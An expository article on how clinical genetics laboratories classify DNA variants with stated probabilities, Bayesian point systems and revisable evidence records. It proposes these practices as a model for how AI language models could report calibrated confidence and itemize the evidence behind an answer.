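# Revisable Classification in Clinical Genomics as a Model for How AI Systems Report Confidence

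## Genetic test results, AI answers and the problem of stating uncertainty

Clinical genomics is the branch of medicine that reads patients' DNA to explain or predict inherited disease. A laboratory compares a patient's DNA with a standard human reference sequence, lists the differences, called *variants*, and reports those that may matter to the patient's health. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) recommended "variant" in place of "mutation" and "polymorphism" because readers tended to assume that a mutation does harm and a polymorphism does not. Laboratories judge separately whether a variant does harm, often have to do so on limited evidence, and sometimes have to change that judgement.

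Clinical genomics has procedures for stating uncertainty openly, with a fixed set of labels, rules for weighing evidence, a shared archive of who reached which conclusion, and ways to amend a report years after the patient received it. Language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary prose, also give answers of mixed reliability to people who may act on them, but so far few comparable procedures exist for those answers.

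### Why most rare variants stay unsettled

*The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average genome contains between 4.3 and 5.3 million variants, based on DNA from roughly 900,000 adults in two research cohorts, UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us. About 98.4% of a person's variants are common, meaning they have a frequency above 1% in that person's ancestry group. These are mostly easy to judge, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare and severe disease.

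The few rare variants in a person's genome are the hard ones to interpret. Wright and colleagues counted rare variants in genes with a known link to single-gene disease and looked them up in ClinVar, the public US database of variant classifications. The average person had one to three that laboratories considered disease-causing or probably disease-causing, and about 50 that they could not classify as either harmful or harmless. The study's two cohorts were not selected for a particular disease, so it is normal to have a few dozen unresolved variants.

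More effort would not soon settle most variants of uncertain significance (VUS). Much of the evidence about a variant comes from whether its other carriers are ill and whether their sick relatives share it. A variant seen in one person allows no such comparison. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) report in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), that only one laboratory has ever submitted a classification for 78% of the more than 4 million unique variants in ClinVar. They infer that most of these variants have probably been seen in only one person. Waiting alone does little. In the data behind *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, 96.7% of variants never changed class, largely because each came up once and nobody had occasion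 to reassess it.

Wright and colleagues found more variants without a settled classification in people of non-European ancestry, partly because the reference datasets include too few people of those ancestries. An "uncertain" result can therefore reflect who has taken part in research as much as the patient's DNA.

### The labels and the people who use them

Richards and colleagues set out five tiers for genetic variants: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign (not disease-causing). The draft successor to their standards, SVC v4.0, keeps the same five (ACMG, 2025). "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, so a *variant of uncertain significance* (VUS) has between about a 10% and 90% probability of causing disease.

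A label such as "pathogenic" describes a variant in relation to a named disease and a pattern of inheritance, so calling a variant pathogenic without naming the disease is an incomplete claim. Richards and colleagues give the example of p.Phe508del, a three-letter deletion that is pathogenic for cystic fibrosis. The disease is recessive, meaning that a person must inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent to have it.

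The laboratory sequences the sample, gathers the evidence, assigns the tier and writes the report. It normally leaves treatment decisions to the clinician, who ordered the test, knows the symptoms and family history, and explains the result. The patient supplies the sample, often has relatives whose DNA could settle the classification, and bears the consequences of the decision.

Two bodies connect the laboratories. ClinVar is an archive maintained by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). According to NCBI's *What is ClinVar?*, its staff do not curate submissions or change classifications on their own initiative. ClinVar displays conflicting classifications, and when a laboratory updates its entry, the earlier version stays available. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a programme funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health, does make such judgements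 through expert panels, which write rules for particular genes, classify difficult variants and resolve disagreements between laboratories. Riggs (2026), in *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)*, counted 40 fully approved variant panels in April 2026. ClinVar gives a panel's classification precedence over a single laboratory's, as NCBI documents, but keeps the laboratory's entry available.

### One result, from sample to amended report

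In an invented case, a 40-year-old woman has hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Her clinician orders a panel test covering many heart genes and sends the laboratory a description of her symptoms. The laboratory sequences the genes, sets aside the common variants, and finds a rare one that alters a heart-muscle protein. No other laboratory has reported it. The evidence leans towards harm but is not strong enough to call the variant likely pathogenic, so the laboratory classifies it as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

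The laboratory reports the variant of uncertain significance (VUS) because the woman is ill and the gene fits her illness. Mighton and colleagues generally advise against reporting such variants in healthy people who take a screening test. Results like hers are common, and about a third of reports from multigene panels include at least one VUS. Her report gives the variant's standard name, the disease, the tier and the evidence, and recommends testing her parents.

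Both parents are healthy and neither carries the variant, so it arose anew in her, which counts as evidence for pathogenicity. The laboratory adds this to the *evidence record*, the dated list of criteria, sources and strengths on which the classification is based. The combined evidence is now enough to classify the variant as likely pathogenic. Moving a variant to a new tier is called *reclassification*. The laboratory amends its report, updates its ClinVar entry and informs the clinician, who calls the patient, a step known as *recontact*. Her children can now be tested for the variant and get a useful result.

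Many cases are less straightforward. Most reclassified variants of uncertain significance (VUS) move towards benign instead, and the process can fail along the way. The parents may be dead, the clinician may have changed jobs, and often nobody pays for a second review.

### How a language model comes to sound sure

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers set these values by training the program to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in huge quantities of text. They then train it further to produce answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

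Fluent wording is weak evidence that a language model's answer is accurate. Almost every page of the training text contains well-formed sentences, so the model gets a lot of practice at producing them. A particular fact about a rare disease may appear on one page or none, and the model can produce an equally smooth sentence in either case. The model's internal probabilities do not directly measure how likely a claim is to be true either. They measure how likely a piece of wording is to come next, and one true claim can have a dozen wordings that divide the probability between them.

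A user can ask a model for its confidence and get an answer such as "90%". *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this *verbalized confidence* is more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. The paper also points out that a model trained to continue text does not, by default, decline to continue. A laboratory can always give "uncertain significance" as a standard answer, but a model needs specific training to practise *abstention*, which means declining to answer or replying that the matter is uncertain. The argument is persuasive as a description of the default, but it doesn't show that the default is permanent, since developers can also train a model against the record of its own right and wrong answers.

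A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect information inside the model. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 models on medical claims with known grades of supporting evidence. A simple statistical readout of each model's internal activity recovered the grade better than chance, but the grades the models wrote when asked were no better than chance. A laboratory would have the same problem if it compiled all the evidence on a variant and then classified it at random. The models tested were openly available and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the largest systems may do better.

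### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model does attach a confidence to each answer. There are two separate ways for the numbers to be good. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers prove true. If *C* is the confidence and *Z* equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means

Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*,

so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is the ability of the confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

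Imagine three models that give the same ten answers, six of them right, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Answer | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| 7 | No | 60% | 90% | 80% |
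| 8 | No | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 9 | No | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | No | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| **AUROC** | | **0.50** | **1.00** | **0.71** |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives 60% confidence to each of its ten answers and six are right. But since every answer has the same score, the scores are useless for deciding which answers to check. Someone with time to check only five would have to pick at random and would find, on average, two of the four errors.

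Model C is just as well calibrated, since four of its five answers marked 80% are right, as are two of its five marked 40%. The same person would check the five answers marked 40% and find three of the four errors. Model B ranks the answers perfectly, but its average confidence is about 95% and its accuracy is 60%. Anyone who took "90%" at face value would accept four wrong answers.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the same point using only two answers, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) does so using a model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30% confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in practice in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they trained a model with a reward for good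 calibration, its calibration error fell but its discrimination did not improve.

Genetic labels have a version of Model A's problem. Because the VUS tier runs from 10% to 90%, a laboratory can correctly place ten variants in it without helping the clinician choose which to investigate. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to divide the tier into VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high, which restores some of the ranking.

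### Pathogenicity, penetrance and severity

A well-calibrated label can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what it measures. The probability that a variant is pathogenic concerns whether it can cause the disease at all. It does not measure the chance that a carrier will fall ill, which is the variant's *penetrance*, or how severe the illness will be.

Haemochromatosis, a build-up of iron in the body, shows that a variant can be clearly pathogenic and still have limited penetrance. Most cases come from inheriting two copies of one variant, C282Y in the *HFE* gene, which is well established as a cause of the disease. Yet *Genetic and lifestyle modifiers of haemochromatosis-related clinical outcomes in HFE C282Y homozygotes* estimates that only 56% of men and 41% of women with two copies will be diagnosed by age 80. *Characterizing the pathogenicity of genetic variants* cites a much lower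 mean penetrance, 6.9%, for more than 5,000 variants in two biobanks. That mean probably understates the risk for someone from an affected family, because biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than average and the set included variants that disrupt a gene as well as those labelled pathogenic. Studies of affected families overestimate penetrance, because they recruit families through people who are already ill.

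If a variant is 95% likely to be pathogenic, and 40% of its carriers would fall ill from it if it is, a carrier's chance of illness from it is 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. A patient who reads the "95%" on the report as the chance of falling ill would think the risk is two and a half times what it is.

The label "pathogenic" would be correct for variants that differ widely in severity. Richards and colleagues give the example of four substitutions at a single position in *FGFR3*, a gene that affects bone growth. Two cause a mild form of short stature, a third causes severe skeletal disease with developmental delay, and the fourth is lethal.

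Laboratories do not always separate pathogenicity from penetrance. *Integrating enriched case data from national laboratory testing with population-based case-control analyses* says current practice rests on a "simplistic assumption" that a variant is either fully penetrant or unrelated to disease. Its analysis flagged 427 variants in three breast-cancer genes as possibly having reduced penetrance, and 240 of them had conflicting classifications in ClinVar. Some of those conflicts may be about how to label a modest risk, with little disagreement over the evidence. ClinGen addresses part of the problem by scoring a disease's severity and the likelihood of developing it in a separate exercise, as Riggs describes.

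People can misread an AI system's confidence in a similar way. "95% sure" describes the chance that an answer is right, not how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong film release date.

### An analogy to test

Which of these procedures could an AI system adopt to state its confidence, flag uncertainty and correct its past outputs under human oversight? There is no established literature on this comparison. It is an analogy that may hold for some steps of the procedure and fail for others.

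The approach used in clinical genomics might also work for AI answers, because stated probabilities, dated evidence records and amended reports don't depend on the subject being DNA. But variants are easier to identify and track than AI answers. A variant has a standard name, so two laboratories can tell that they are classifying the same thing, and either can find it again ten years later. A model's answer is prose, often with several claims in it, and the question it responds to may never recur in the same words. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time someone finds a mistake in the answer.

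## Turning evidence into a label with a stated probability

The probabilities behind the five labels come from cancer genetics. *Sequence Variant Classification* (Plon, Eccles and colleagues, 2008) proposed five classes of variant, ordered by how likely the variant is to be pathogenic, and attached advice about the patient's relatives to each class. According to a table Mayo Clinic adapted from the paper, doctors should test relatives for the variant and recommend full high-risk surveillance when that probability is above 95%. Between 5% and 95%, they should not use the variant to predict a relative's risk and should go by family history instead. A 99% threshold separates "likely" from "definitely" pathogenic, but the advice is the same for both.

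Richards and colleagues lowered that threshold to 90% in 2015. Laboratories had been using "likely" in very different ways, so they set a common definition, which they acknowledged was arbitrary. They knew that a cancer guideline used 95%, but judged that clinicians and patients would tolerate a slightly higher chance of error. A variant with a 92% probability of being pathogenic is therefore uncertain under the 2008 scheme and likely pathogenic under the 2015 one.

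They also conceded that most variants lacked the data for a numerical probability. So laboratories knew what "likely pathogenic" was supposed to mean but could not calculate whether a particular variant qualified.

### Twenty-eight kinds of evidence

Richards and colleagues wrote a checklist for laboratories on behalf of the ACMG and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), and geneticists call it the "ACMG/AMP" system. Laner, in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, counts 28 *evidence criteria* in it. Each has a code, a direction (towards pathogenic or towards benign) and a strength. Evidence that a variant is pathogenic can be supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Evidence that it is benign can be supporting or strong, and one "stand-alone" criterion is enough by itself to classify a variant as benign when it is too common to cause a rare disease.

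| Code | What the laboratory found | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| PVS1 | The variant should abolish the gene's product | Very strong, pathogenic |
| PS2 | The variant is new in the patient, and neither parent has it | Strong, pathogenic |
| PS3 | A laboratory assay shows damage | Strong, pathogenic |
| PM2 | Population databases do not contain the variant | Moderate, pathogenic |
| PP4 | The symptoms or family history point to this one gene | Supporting, pathogenic |
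| BP4 | Prediction software finds no damage | Supporting, benign |
| BS1 | The variant is more common than the disease would allow | Strong, benign |

These strengths are professional judgements. The workgroup drew criteria and weights from in-house protocols that eleven laboratories shared, tested them on variants its members had already classified, and asked other laboratories for comments.

A laboratory labels a variant by looking up the combination of criteria it meets in a list of rules. *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* reports 18 rules: eight for pathogenic, six for likely pathogenic, two for likely benign and two for benign. For example, a variant that meets one strong criterion and one moderate criterion is classified as likely pathogenic. A variant is a VUS if it satisfies none of the rules or if the evidence is contradictory.

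The workgroup presented a point system at a workshop in November 2013, and most respondents preferred it. The workgroup rejected it because exact points would imply a quantitative understanding of each criterion that the science did not support.

### The arithmetic inside the rules

*Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the 18 rules had a consistent underlying probability. There was no particular reason to expect one, because the committee had not considered Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, when it wrote the rules.

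Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The calculation starts from the odds before anyone looks at the evidence (the *prior*) and multiplies them by one factor for each piece of evidence. The result is the *posterior*. Each factor is the number of times more often that evidence turns up for pathogenic variants than for benign ones. A factor of 1 is no evidence at all, and a factor below 1 points towards benign. In terms of probabilities, if *P* is the prior and *O* is all the factors multiplied together,

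posterior = (*O* × *P*) / ((*O* − 1) × *P* + 1).

Multiplying the factors is only legitimate if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another. Tavtigian and colleagues assumed that they were.

They then needed a size for each factor, which the rules help determine. One strong criterion plus one moderate criterion makes a variant likely pathogenic, and so does one strong criterion plus two supporting ones. If the two combinations are equally strong, one moderate criterion is worth two supporting criteria. Because factors multiply, the moderate factor must be the square of the supporting factor. Throughout the rules, two weaker criteria can similarly replace one stronger criterion. Tavtigian and colleagues tried other exponents in place of the square, and found that an exponent of exactly 2 gave identical odds to seven pairs of pathogenic rules and ten pairs of likely pathogenic rules.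 No other exponent they tried matched more than one pair.

If the odds for each strength of evidence are the square of the odds for the next weaker one, setting one value determines the rest. Tavtigian and colleagues gave very strong evidence odds of 350, which makes the odds 18.7 for strong evidence, 4.33 for moderate and 2.08 for supporting.

The figure of 350 comes from the 90% threshold, not from measurements in patients. Going from a prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to a posterior of 90% (9 to 1) requires multiplying the odds by 81. The weakest combinations that count as likely pathogenic, such as one strong and one moderate criterion, multiply the odds by 350 to the power ¾, which is about 81, so they just reach 90%. The resulting percentages are what the 2015 rules imply if one accepts the prior and the threshold. Only later evidence about the variants can show whether the labels prove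 right that often.

Tavtigian and colleagues chose a prior of 10% for three reasons. A test of a panel of relevant genes might turn up about ten variants, of which perhaps one is the cause. Researchers had measured similar priors for several types of variant in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*, the best-known breast-cancer genes. Under the 2015 rules, a variant with no evidence either way is a VUS, so the prior has to lie between 10% and 90%.

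Two of the 18 rules did not match the calculated probabilities. Under the 2015 rules, two strong criteria make a variant "pathogenic", but its calculated probability is 97.5%, below the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues required for that label. One very strong and one moderate criterion make a variant only "likely pathogenic", although its calculated probability is 99.4%. No choice of prior and odds made all 18 rules consistent. Tavtigian and colleagues were more concerned about the first mismatch, because overstating the evidence that a variant is pathogenic is more likely to lead to a serious clinical error.

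Sixteen out of 18 is still a good result for rules that a committee wrote by consensus, though it is a little less impressive because the model had three adjustable numbers (the exponent, the top odds and the prior) to fit them with.

### Adding points

Two years later the same group replaced the multiplication with addition in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020). Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each piece of evidence can get points in proportion to the logarithm of its odds. Supporting evidence gets 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and evidence that a variant is benign gets negative points. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08.

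A total of 0 to 5 points makes a variant a VUS, 6 to 9 likely pathogenic, and 10 or more pathogenic. The table gives the posterior for several totals. The system assumes a prior of 10%, so its posteriors are those in the 10% column.

| Points | Label | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | VUS | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | VUS | 4% | 32.5% | 81% |
| 4 | VUS | 16% | 67.5% | 95% |
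| 5 | VUS | 28% | 81% | 97.5% |
| 6 | Likely pathogenic | 45% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 8 | Likely pathogenic | 78% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| 10 | Pathogenic | 94% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Suppose the invented woman with the thickened heart muscle has a variant that is missing from population databases (2 points) and that software predicts is damaging (1 point). These 3 points give a 50% probability that the variant is pathogenic, well inside the uncertain range. Testing then shows that neither of her parents carries it. If the laboratory has confirmed by DNA that they are her biological parents, this is strong evidence (4 points). The total rises to 7 points and the probability to 95%, so the variant is classified as likely pathogenic. If the laboratory only assumes that they are her biological parents, the evidence is moderate (2 points). The total is then 5 points and the probability 81%, so the variant remains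 uncertain.

The point system also covers conflicting evidence, on which the 2015 rules gave little guidance. In examples from Tavtigian and colleagues, two strong criteria for pathogenicity and one supporting criterion against it total 7 points, so the variant is still classified as likely pathogenic. If the opposing criterion is strong instead of supporting, the total is 4 points and the variant is a VUS.

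The points usually give a variant the label it already had. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied them to 6,606 variants and changed the classification of 299, or 4.5%. Of 1,773 variants previously classified as pathogenic, 79 dropped to likely pathogenic and 43 dropped further, to uncertain.

### When the prior does not fit the patient

According to the 2020 paper, one weakness of the points is that they lock in a narrow range of priors. The total measures only the evidence, but the cut-offs between labels assume that every variant started with a 10% probability of being pathogenic. If the prior is 1%, a variant with 6 points has a 45% probability. The laboratory would still label it "likely pathogenic", which the reader would take to mean at least 90%.

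A prior well below 10% is plausible. Mighton and colleagues point out that variants have a lower prior in people who take a test without symptoms or a family history of the disease. In *Stepwise ABC system for classification of any type of genetic variant*, Houge, Laner and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection about large gene panels, many of which now cover 500 to 2,500 genes. These panels find many more harmless variants for each one that matters. They add that 10% is too low when the symptoms already point to one gene.

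An error in the prior can be expressed in points. Lowering the prior from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11, which is equivalent to subtracting about 3.3 points. Raising it from 10% to 50% is equivalent to adding 3 points. A wrong prior can therefore shift the result as much as overlooking a moderate criterion and a supporting one together.

Tavtigian and colleagues calculated that the 2015 rules work for prior probabilities between 10% and 32%. Below 10%, the weakest combinations of evidence for "likely pathogenic" no longer reach a 90% probability. Above 32%, two supporting benign criteria no longer bring the probability below 10%, as the "likely benign" label requires.

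A fixed prior allows a variant to keep the same classification across patients. If laboratories gave each patient a separate prior, ClinVar would have to show the same variant as likely pathogenic in one person and uncertain in another. Laner distinguishes *classification*, which means determining whether a variant can cause a disease, from *interpretation*, which means determining whether it explains a particular patient's illness. With a fixed prior, however, the stated probability can be badly wrong for a patient whose situation is unusual, and a clinician who sees only the label has no warning of this.

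### Counting the same evidence twice

The other weak point is the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a variant has two moderate pieces of evidence worth 2 points each, so the correct total is 4 and the probability that it is pathogenic is 67.5%. The laboratory then finds another article, does not notice that it describes the same observation as one of the first two, and adds 2 more points. The total is now 6, the stated probability is 90%, and the label changes from uncertain to likely pathogenic, even though the laboratory has learned nothing new about the variant.

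Evidence can be counted twice even when each article is counted only once, because two criteria may measure the same thing. Laner's slides rule out combining PVS1, for variants expected to abolish the gene's product, with PS3, for a damaging assay result. An assay that finds the product missing largely confirms the loss already assumed under PVS1. PVS1 alone gives 8 points and a likely pathogenic label. Adding PS3 would raise the total to 12, well within the pathogenic range.

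A more basic version of the mistake is to count somebody else's conclusion as evidence. The 2015 standards had two criteria, PP5 and BP6, for variants that a reputable source had already classified. If that source had relied on the same family study and assay as the laboratory, a laboratory using PP5 counted them twice. Laner now calls PP5 invalid and says the first rule of classification is never to adopt an opinion uncritically, whether it comes from a database, an article, a genetic report or an AI tool. The classifier should look for the underlying evidence. Richards and colleagues had themselves advised laboratories to check whether the observations in a database were independent, and warned that many disease databases repeat incorrect claims from published papers.

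### The draft successor, SVC v4.0

The draft SVC v4.0 adopts the point system that the 2015 workgroup declined. ACMG describes two main types of evidence in the system: observations of people, and predictive and functional data about the variant. Decision trees guide the classifier to a number of points. For variants that cut a protein short, the 2015 standards listed caveats but, as Laner notes, gave laboratories no instructions on what to do about them. The draft turns those caveats into steps for the classifier to follow.

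ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a software team's notes on an early draft, describes new codes that include their points. For example, "CLN_DNV_+4" means 4 points for a variant that is new in the patient. Classifiers may use only the higher of the scores for protein change and disrupted splicing (the step in which a cell edits a gene's RNA copy), which removes one source of double counting. The notes divide uncertain variants by points: 0 to 1 is VUS-low, 2 to 3 is VUS-mid and 4 to 5 is VUS-high. At a prior of 10%, the probability that a variant is pathogenic is about 10–19% in the low band, 32–50% in the middle and 68–81% in the high band.

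One change in the draft that ELLA's developers describe would affect a great many variants. Absence from population databases counted as moderate evidence in 2015, but in the draft it adds no points by itself. Most rare variants are harmless, so rarity is weak evidence that a variant is harmful. In the invented case, the change would reduce the woman's total from 7 to 5 if her other points stayed the same, making her variant a VUS-high.

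The sources use different cut-offs for "benign". An expert panel on *RS1*, a gene linked to an inherited eye disease, used the 2020 cut-offs, as reported in *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation*. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, a study of a breast-cancer gene, left variants with −1 point in the uncertain tier. SVC v4.0 has a third set of cut-offs, which Laner gives. This set matches the expected classifications in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, a March 2026 poster by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues.

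| Cut-offs | Uncertain | Likely benign | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RS1* panel | 0 to 5 | −1 to −6 | −7 or lower |
| *BRCA2* study | −1 to 5 | −2 to −6 | −7 or lower |
| SVC v4.0 draft | 0 to 5 | −1 to −3 | −4 or lower |

Laner attributes the difference between the −7 and −4 cutoffs for "benign" to the probability assigned to that label. The 2015 standards set no probability for "benign", and the Bayesian model assumed 0.1%. The draft uses 1%. With a prior of 10%, the probability first falls below 0.1% at −7 points and below 1% at −4. A variant with a single strong benign criterion would therefore move from likely benign to benign when the new standards took effect, with no change in the evidence.

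The dispute over −1 comes from the prior. A variant with no evidence starts with a 10% probability of being pathogenic, at the edge of "likely benign", and one supporting benign criterion lowers that to 5%. Reaching "likely pathogenic" from the same prior takes 6 points. The arithmetic is sound, but it means that "likely benign" requires very little evidence. When Biesecker and colleagues tested the draft with experienced curators, 42% of them disagreed with a "likely benign" label for two of the variants that had only −1 point.

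SVC v4.0 was still unpublished in autumn 2026, although ELLA's developers had expected it in 2024. According to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*, the first trial version of the scoring calculator appeared in April 2025 and the third pilot opened on 14 July 2026, four months later than Biesecker and colleagues had anticipated. Details were still changing that month, including a rule for rounding scores. In October 2026 ClinGen still described the framework as a draft and the calculator as unsuitable for clinical use.

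### A rival that separates function from clinical fit

Houge and colleagues doubt that a single scale can classify variants adequately. A VUS label can mean that nobody knows anything about the variant, that the evidence conflicts, or that the variant falls just short of likely pathogenic. Their ABC system replaces the single scale with two grades. Step A grades what the variant does to the gene, from 1 for normal function to 5 for a proven effect. Step B grades how the variant relates to the patient's condition, from 1 for "the right type of gene" to 5 for a pathogenic variant with high penetrance. Either grade can be 0 when too little is known. The optional step C selects a standard comment for the report.

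The system splits the VUS tier in step A. A variant with no useful information available gets grade 0. One that plausibly affects the gene gets grade 3, and the laboratory can report it as a variant of interest if the patient's symptoms fit.

The deletion p.Phe508del in the cystic fibrosis gene shows what the second, clinical grade adds. Houge and colleagues describe two young adults who each have one copy. In both, the variant is pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP system and has a functional grade of 5. One of them has nasal polyps, which the gene could help explain, so the clinical grade is 2 and the comment mentions a susceptibility variant. The other has a swollen aorta, which is unrelated to the gene, so the clinical grade is 0 and the comment states that the test found no explanation.

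They also object to the Bayesian arithmetic because its prior is fixed, the square-root relation between strengths reflects no biological reality, and a calculator can give a false sense of objectivity. The last two criticisms are fair, since Tavtigian and colleagues fitted the numbers to the rules. But the ABC system has no better source of numbers. For instance, it assigns a range of 50–90% to functional grade 3 and leaves the classifier to judge whether a variant belongs there.

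Giving clinical fit too much weight is also risky. In one case from Houge and colleagues, a variant in a fetus with a very distinctive brain disorder was a VUS under ACMG/AMP, but was classified as pathogenic under the ABC system because the clinical match was so good. That may well be right for the family, but another laboratory that finds the same variant in someone with vaguer symptoms should not adopt the classification. Houge and colleagues sensibly recommend that databases store the functional grade.

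The evidence for the ABC system is thin so far. The first author graded every case alone in the 2021 paper, so the results cannot show whether two laboratories would agree. The European Society of Human Genetics hosted a prototype on its website, but its board had not endorsed the system. Houge has since posted a second version in *Stepwise ABC system variant classification of any type of genetic variant* and cited a published comparison with ACMG/AMP on ten difficult cases.

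### An itemized record for AI answers

An AI system that answers a question and adds only "90% confident" gives its user about as little to check as a laboratory that reports a label without its criteria. Laner's slides include a variant that someone had called likely pathogenic based on three criteria, one of which pointed towards benign. Because the criteria were listed, Laner could recalculate the score. It was at most 2 points, which corresponds to about a 32% probability that the variant is pathogenic, while the label implied at least 90%. With only the label, anyone checking it would have had to classify the variant from scratch to find the mistake.

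ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format for SVC v4.0, shows what a full evidence record might contain. The record begins with the claim that a specific variant causes a specific condition, with a specific pattern of inheritance and level of penetrance. A tree of evidence follows, and every branch has a score, the rule that produced it and the data behind it. The record also names who evaluated and submitted the classification, and when.

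An AI system could produce something similar. Suppose a user asks whether a medicine interacts with grapefruit juice, and the system answers "yes, 90%" based on three sources worth 2 points each and a prior of 10%. If a journal later retracts one source, anyone with the itemized record can subtract 2 points and arrive at 67.5%. Someone who thinks the prior should have been 50%, because the medicine belongs to a family with many such interactions, can change that too. A reader given only "90%" can't make either correction or tell whether the answer depended on the retracted source.

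The record would have to include more than the model's own account, because a model can list sources it did not use, or misreport what they contain, as easily as it can state a percentage. A person or a separate program would have to open each source and confirm that it supports the claim. Assigning points to the evidence is a harder problem. Geneticists have 28 criteria and have argued for a decade about how much each should count, but there is no agreed figure for the strength of a news article or a manufacturer's leaflet. The 2015 workgroup objected that exact points imply an understanding nobody has, and that objection applies more strongly here.

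Independence is also harder to defend for an AI system's evidence. A family study and a laboratory assay usually go wrong for different reasons, but web pages often share an error because one writer copied another. Suppose a system finds five pages that support a claim and gives each 1 point. From a prior of 10%, five independent pages would raise the probability to 81%. If four of the writers had copied the fifth, the correct figure would be 19%. Asking the same model five times has the same flaw, since all five answers come from the same training.

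ClinGen's format limits this kind of inflation with caps. In its worked example, two groups of affected patients score 2.5 and 3 points, and the cap reduces their total from 5.5 to 5. An AI system could likewise group its sources by origin and cap what each group contributes. It would need to know where each page got its information, which many pages do not show. The cautious default would be to treat sources of unknown origin as copies. The five pages would then count for 1 point until someone found that two of the writers had checked the facts separately.

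## Calibrating prediction software before its scores count as evidence

The invented heart patient's variant received 1 point because software predicted that it was damaging. Geneticists call this kind of software a *variant-effect predictor*. Most predictors score *missense* variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another, using information such as how rarely that position has changed during evolution. They can score almost every possible missense variant, including ones nobody has seen in a patient, so laboratories often have a score when they have little other evidence.

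Developers choose their own scales, so a score of 0.8 may only mean that a variant ranks above one that scored 0.7, not that it has an 80% chance of being pathogenic. Before a laboratory can give a score any points, somebody has to find out how often variants with that score turn out to be pathogenic.

### Why the 2015 standards capped predictors

Richards and colleagues let laboratories count software predictions only as supporting evidence, the weakest level, and only if several programs agreed. They did not specify how many programs or which cut-offs to use, so laboratories often relied on the cut-offs that developers suggested. Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many programs use the same data and some combine the scores of others.

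In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) tested the suggested cut-offs of three popular predictors, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD. None justified even 1 point, alone or in any combination. A score at CADD's cut-off of 20 was about six times as common among benign variants as among pathogenic ones, so laboratories that counted it towards "pathogenic" were using evidence that pointed towards "benign".

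The cap limited the damage from cut-offs like these, but it also meant that an extreme score from a good predictor counted no more than a borderline one.

### From a score to points

To replace the cap, Pejaver and colleagues needed variants of known status that the predictors had not learned from. They took the rare missense variants that laboratories had placed on the pathogenic or benign side in ClinVar by December 2019, and dropped any with conflicting classifications or no documented criteria. Then they removed the variants that developers had used to train the predictors, as far as lists of those variants were available. For predictors that combine other predictors, they removed the components' training variants too. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.

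They also needed a prior, which ClinVar can't supply because it contains a much larger share of pathogenic variants than people's genomes do. They estimated it by measuring how many rare missense variants in gnomAD, a population database, resembled known pathogenic variants. The result was 4.41%, less than half the 10% that the points system assumes.

For each score *s*, they then took a narrow window of similar scores containing at least 100 classified variants, and calculated

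likelihood ratio at *s* = (share of all pathogenic variants that score near *s*) / (share of all benign variants that score near *s*).

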